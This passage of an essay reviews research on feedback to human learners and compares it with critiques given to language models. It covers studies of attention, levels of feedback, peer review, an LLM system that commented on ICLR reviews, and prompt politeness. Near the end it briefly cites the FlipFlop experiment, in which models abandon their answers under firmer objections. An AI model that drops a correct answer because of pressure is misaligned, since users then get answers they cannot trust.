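In the original analysis, the second row compares feedback that includes the correct solution with feedback that doesn't. Hattie and Timperley instead label it as a comparison between feedback on right answers and feedback on wrong ones, and conclude that people learn more from hearing what they got right. Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that feedback about success and feedback about failure differ in their average effect.

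The table compares different studies, so it can't prove that praise itself weakens feedback. Experimenters who used praise may also have chosen different tasks or participants.

*Feedback Interventions*, a short 1998 article by Kluger and DeNisi, explains the pattern by where feedback directs attention. People compare their performance with a goal and try to close the gap, but they act only on gaps they attend to. Feedback can turn their attention to the details of the task, to the task as a whole or to themselves. Someone who starts thinking about themselves has less attention left for the work, and their feelings may also interfere with it. If a teacher says "I expected better from you" about the answer of 45 km/h, the student may wonder what the teacher thinks of them and never look at the averaging step.

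On this account, praise and destructive criticism can do harm in the same way, because both are about the person. The harm should be greatest on complex tasks, which need the most attention. Kluger and DeNisi observe that the people who most need feedback therefore tend to benefit least from it. The opposite can happen with models. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, feedback helped the small model far more than the large one.

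Kluger and DeNisi also question whether more specific feedback is always better. They report inconsistent evidence both for that idea and for a revised claim that moderate detail works best. They recommend combining feedback with clear goals, which keep attention on the task, and testing whether the feedback works.

### Goals, progress and next steps

Hattie and Timperley propose that good feedback answers three questions: what the goal is, how the learner is progressing towards it, and what to do next. The third corresponds to the "future" types of feedback in LLF-Bench. Hattie and Timperley also distinguish four levels at which a comment can operate. The examples below apply these levels to the car problem.

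| Level | What the comment is about | Comment on the answer of 45 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right, and what it lacks | "45 is wrong. The answer is 40." |
| Process | The method behind the work | "Divide total distance by total time." |
| Self-regulation | How learners check and direct their own work | "You know how to get a distance from a speed and a time. Use that to test 45." |
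| Self | The learner as a person | "You're good at maths." |

Hattie and Timperley argue that comments about the self are the least effective because they contain almost no information about the task. Comments on process and self-regulation help with deeper learning. Comments on the task are the most common in classrooms and are useful when they lead the learner to a better method. However, the improvements often don't carry over to other questions, and the same limit applies to a critique that tells a model only that the answer is 40.

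A comment can also address the wrong goal. Hattie and Timperley describe teachers who comment on spelling and presentation when the pupils' task was to create a mood in a story. The comments may all be correct, but they don't help the pupils create that mood. An AI critic that receives the output without the instruction is likely to make the same mistake.

They also find that feedback helps more when a learner misunderstands the material than when the learner doesn't know it. A learner who is new to the material can't connect the comment to anything and needs teaching instead. Similarly, on the history question in *Feedback Friction*, a hint to review the timeline didn't help a model name the right crop.

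In Ruth Butler's 1988 research, pupils learned from written comments alone, but not from marks alone or from comments accompanied by marks or praise. Many AI critics give a score with their comments, so it would be worth checking whether the score affects the revision. But pupils can compare marks with classmates, and a model revising a draft has no similar reason to be distracted by a score.

In another experiment, Kulhavy and colleagues (1985) gave people reading passages with multiple-choice questions. The simplest feedback gave the correct answer, and longer versions also discussed the wrong options or explained them with sentences from the passage. People who got the simplest version did better afterwards. The researchers suggest that discussing the errors may have made them easier to remember. Readers who were confident of their answers made good use of the feedback however complex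 it was.

### How much depends on information

Hattie and Timperley averaged the results of 12 earlier meta-analyses, giving each the same weight, and put the average effect of feedback at 0.79, nearly twice Kluger and DeNisi's figure. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, went back to the original studies and gave more weight to more precise results. They removed duplicates and studies outside education, which left 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants.

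The average effect size (d) was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. After Wisniewski and colleagues removed 35 extreme values, the average fell to 0.48. One earlier meta-analysis, on music as a reward, had reported effects above 10, and they couldn't work out how its author had calculated them.

The type of feedback made a large difference.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
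|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective (right or wrong, usually with the correct answer) | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. They describe the best feedback as telling students what mistakes they made, why they made them and how to avoid them next time. That sounds much like a critique that locates a problem, explains it and suggests a fix, but their formal definition of "high-information" feedback requires corrective feedback plus information that helps students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation. The figure of 0.99 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason or a next step, and it rests on only 42 effects, which vary widely.

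The overall average may be too high as well. Studies with a control group gave a d of 0.42, compared with 0.63 for studies that only tested the same people before and after. People in the before-and-after studies may have improved anyway, and measuring a model's gain from critiques has the same weakness if there is no control without a critique. Journal articles gave a d of 0.49 and dissertations 0.36, which suggests that researchers publish disappointing results less often.

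Feedback had a smaller effect on motivation (0.33) than on knowledge and understanding (0.51). About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and in 86% of those cases the feedback was reward or punishment with little information. A comment that explains an error therefore seems less likely to discourage people than a bare judgement.

### Which comments writers act on

The meta-analyses sort feedback into broad types. Nelson and Schunn (2008), in *The nature of feedback*, studied individual comments, which makes their work more relevant to phrasing. They examined 1,073 pieces of feedback that students wrote on each other's papers in an online review system, and recorded whether each piece summarised the paper, identified a problem, offered a solution, gave a location, explained itself, or used praise or softened language. They also recorded whether the paper's writer understood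 the comment, agreed with it and acted on it in the next draft.

Nelson and Schunn theorized that these features of feedback affect revision indirectly. For instance, a solution might help the writer understand the problem, which might make the writer more likely to fix it. They tested two such intermediate steps, understanding and agreement, and only understanding was significantly linked to whether writers made the change.

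| Feature of the comment | Link with the writer's understanding |
|---|---|
| A solution | Better |
| The location of the problem | Better |
| A summary of what the writer had done | Better |
| An explanation of the problem | Worse |

Explanations may have had this result because students wrote the comments, and students may not explain things well. Earlier studies had given mixed results. In one, adults learning English improved after a teacher explained the feedback in a five-minute conversation, but in another, tenth-graders' drafts got worse after long explanations from other pupils. Because their own study also used comments from fellow students, Nelson and Schunn had expected writers to act less often on comments with explanations. Reviewers may also explain more when a problem is already hard to understand. Nobody assigned the features at random, so the study can't separate these possibilities.

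In experiments on AI critics, feedback rarely includes a summary of the draft. A human reviewer might begin with "Your thesis is that the country became more democratic in this period." If the writer meant something else, the summary alone reveals a problem. For the answer of 45 km/h, a critic could begin with "You added the two speeds and divided by two." A summary adds little when the answer is this short, but for a long report it could show the receiver that the critic misread the draft and that some of its comments may therefore be wrong.

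Nelson and Schunn measured whether writers made the requested change, the equivalent of adherence in models, but not whether the new draft was better. They also distinguish performance, which is improvement on the same task, from learning, which carries over to new tasks. They cite evidence that feedback without explanations can improve performance without improving learning. Developers face a similar choice between critiques meant to improve one revision and critiques meant to train a model.

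### Asking for advice and expressing high standards

The wording of the request can change what people write. Yoon, Blunden and colleagues (2019), in *Why Asking for Advice Is More Effective Than Asking for Feedback*, had about 200 people comment on a job application letter for a tutoring post, asking some for "feedback" and others for "advice". People asked for feedback tended to write vague praise. Those asked for advice named 34% more areas to improve and 56% more ways to improve them. The researchers suggest that "feedback" prompts people to judge past performance, while "advice" prompts them to think about what the recipient could do next.

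A developer could easily test the same change in a critic's prompt, but the prompt can also ask directly for the location, reason and remedy of each fault, which relies less on the associations of a single word. The human result also concerns the number of suggestions, and a longer list from an AI critic may contain more false alarms.

In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager and colleagues (2014) changed how students understood criticism without changing the criticism itself. Seventh-graders wrote essays about a personal hero, and their teachers wrote critical comments on them. The researchers then randomly attached one of two notes to each essay, without telling the teachers which student got which. One note said only that the comments were there to provide feedback. The other said that the teacher was giving them because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them."

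Students could choose whether to revise. Among Black students, 17% revised after the plain note and about 70% after the note about high expectations. Among White students, the share rose from about 62% to 87%. The experiment had only 44 students, so these percentages are imprecise. In a second experiment, the note about high expectations also improved the quality of the final drafts. The effects were generally larger for Black students, especially those who trusted their school less. The researchers think that a student may suspect that criticism reflects bias, and that the note gives the student a reason to take the criticism as help.

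### An AI that comments on reviewers' comments

In most of the human studies, a person wrote the feedback. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), an AI gave feedback to people who were themselves critics, the volunteers reviewing papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. Authors often complain that reviews contain comments too vague to act on, such as "not novel".

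The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a paper and one of its reviews. It looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It didn't propose new criticisms. It worked in several steps:

1. Two copies of the model each wrote a list of suggestions for the reviewer.
2. A third call merged the lists.
3. A fourth removed suggestions that were wrong, unclear or trivial.
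4. A fifth paired each suggestion with the comment it referred to.
5. Automatic tests checked that the suggestions were constructive, spoke to the reviewer, added something to the original comment and had the right format. If they failed twice, the reviewer got nothing.

One reviewer had criticised a paper for paying limited attention to visual tasks other than classification. The system suggested asking the authors how the method might work for object detection or segmentation, and what difficulties would arise. The reviewer pasted the questions into the review word for word.

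Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. Of the 22,467 selected, 18,946 received it. The system judged 2,692 of the others already good enough, and 829 sets of suggestions failed the tests. Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Even if none of the selected reviews without feedback had changed, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly led to more changes.

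The effects on later stages were smaller. These figures compare everyone selected with everyone not selected.

| Average number of words | Not selected | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| In the authors' reply | 807 | 855 |
| In the reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 | 116 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Thakkar and colleagues take the longer replies as a sign that authors and reviewers were more engaged, which is plausible, but length doesn't measure the quality of a discussion. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The study didn't measure whether the papers improved.

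Reviews usually improve when reviewers follow the advice. Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. That figure looks more impressive than the randomised results, but it covers only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Claude estimated that reviewers overall adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or fewer than one in five.

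Adopting a suggestion doesn't always make a review more useful. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The new question is more specific, but it replaces a question the authors had already answered with a request for more work.

Reviewers who received fewer suggestions were more likely to adopt all of them, which fits the idea that short lists are easier to act on. But the length of the list depended on the review, so a reviewer with one suggestion may have had a simpler problem to fix.

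The experiment also suggests that a developer could have a second model check an AI critic's feedback for vague points and for questions already answered in the draft, before the receiver sees it. The system at ICLR, which used a model from 2024, took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the receiver's revisions, which this study can't show.

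### What carries over to models

Several parts of a comment seem to matter for both people and models, though often for different reasons.

| Part of the comment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Went with better understanding in students' writing | Fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many puzzle answers as a random location |
| Reason | Mixed, and possibly unhelpful when students explain badly | Leaving it out of *CriticGen*'s training data made revisions less successful |
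| Next step | Solutions went with better understanding | Written guidance in MINT helped far more than "good" or "bad" |
| Correct answer | Larger effect with it than without it | Barely more useful than a verdict in the tests by Zhang and colleagues |
| Praise | Little effect | No established benefit |
| Assurance | Made students more willing to revise | No established benefit |

Giving the location of a problem saves both people and models from searching for it. This benefit doesn't depend on how the reader feels about the comment, so the result should carry over from people to models.

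The evidence on giving reasons applies less directly to AI critics. An AI critic may explain better than a student does, and a model can read a long explanation without getting tired. But Nelson and Schunn's result suggests that a bad explanation can make a correct comment harder to use.

People and models also differ in how they use a correct answer. A student who sees that the answer is 40 may work backwards to find the mistake, and can remember the answer if the same question comes up in a test. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely even reproduced an answer they had been given. The human studies don't separate copying from learning, so the larger effect of feedback that includes a correct solution doesn't prove that people understood the solution.

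Yeager and colleagues' result has the weakest parallel in models. Their note worked largely by persuading students to revise at all. A model that receives a draft, a critique and a request to revise will normally revise the draft, so a critic doesn't have to overcome that reluctance. Models sometimes repeat an answer after good feedback, as in *Feedback Friction*, but nothing in those experiments points to mistrust or hurt pride as the cause. Assuring a model that it can meet a high standard might still change its output, because models learn from text in which people respond to encouragement. That would need its own test, and a positive result wouldn't show that the model has self-esteem to protect.

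The attention theory may have a loose counterpart in models. Irrelevant sentences can mislead a model, as those added to the maths problems in GSM-IC do, so several lines of reassurance could interfere for reasons unrelated to emotion. A critic has little reason to include them without evidence that they help.

Praise is more useful when it tells the receiver what to keep. "You read the two speeds correctly, so leave them as they are" could prevent an unnecessary change, whereas "Great effort!" gives the receiver nothing to do.

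### Polite, rude and emotional wording

If models responded to tone as people do, a polite critique might lead to better revisions than a rude one. Most experiments vary the tone of the original request rather than the tone of a critique, and their results conflict.

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin et al., 2024) tested models on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese at several levels of politeness. Rude requests often led to worse answers, but very polite ones weren't reliably better than moderately polite ones, and the best level differed between languages. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found the reverse for rudeness. It gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones, and accuracy was 80.8% with very polite wording and 84.8% with very rude wording. That difference amounts to two questions out of 50, so it is weak evidence that rudeness helps.

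Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) repeated each question many times in *Prompting Science Report 1* and found that politeness improved answers to some questions and worsened answers to others, with no easy way to predict which. A test with few questions could therefore favour either tone by chance, which helps explain why small tests disagree. In a later report, they found that neither threatening models nor offering them money generally had a significant effect on benchmark scores.

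Experiments on emotional wording also don't show that models simply do better with encouragement. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li and colleagues, 2023) added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to requests and reported better results. *NegativePrompt* (2024) added discouraging sentences instead and also reported improvements. If both kinds help, the benefit may come from emphasis, extra text or a chance match with the training data, and it is hard to attribute to protecting the model's confidence.

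These studies involve models from 2025 or earlier. A critique also differs from a request because its tone may imply something about how wrong the answer is, whereas rudeness in a request doesn't change the task. The comments below all make the same point about the car problem.

| Tone | Comment |
|---|---|
| Plain | "The plain average ignores that the car spends twice as long at 30 km/h." |
| Courteous | "Please look at the plain average again. It ignores that the car spends twice as long at 30 km/h." |
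| Hedged | "Nice work! Could the plain average perhaps be ignoring the time at each speed?" |
| Rude | "Only a fool would use the plain average. The car spends twice as long at 30 km/h." |

The courteous comment adds only a request. The hedged one also sounds polite, but it makes the critic seem less certain, leaves out the detail about "twice as long" and praises a wrong answer. Studies of students give some reason to avoid this style when the critic is sure of the fault. Nelson and Schunn cite work in which questions alerted students to a possible problem but left them unsure how to revise, and other work in which softened suggestions confused students writing in a second language.

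The closest evidence for models is the FlipFlop experiment, where firmer objections made models abandon more answers, but it tested how certain an objection sounds, not how courteous it is. To separate the two effects, a test would have to give one receiving model the same fault, reason and remedy in each tone, for both right and wrong answers.
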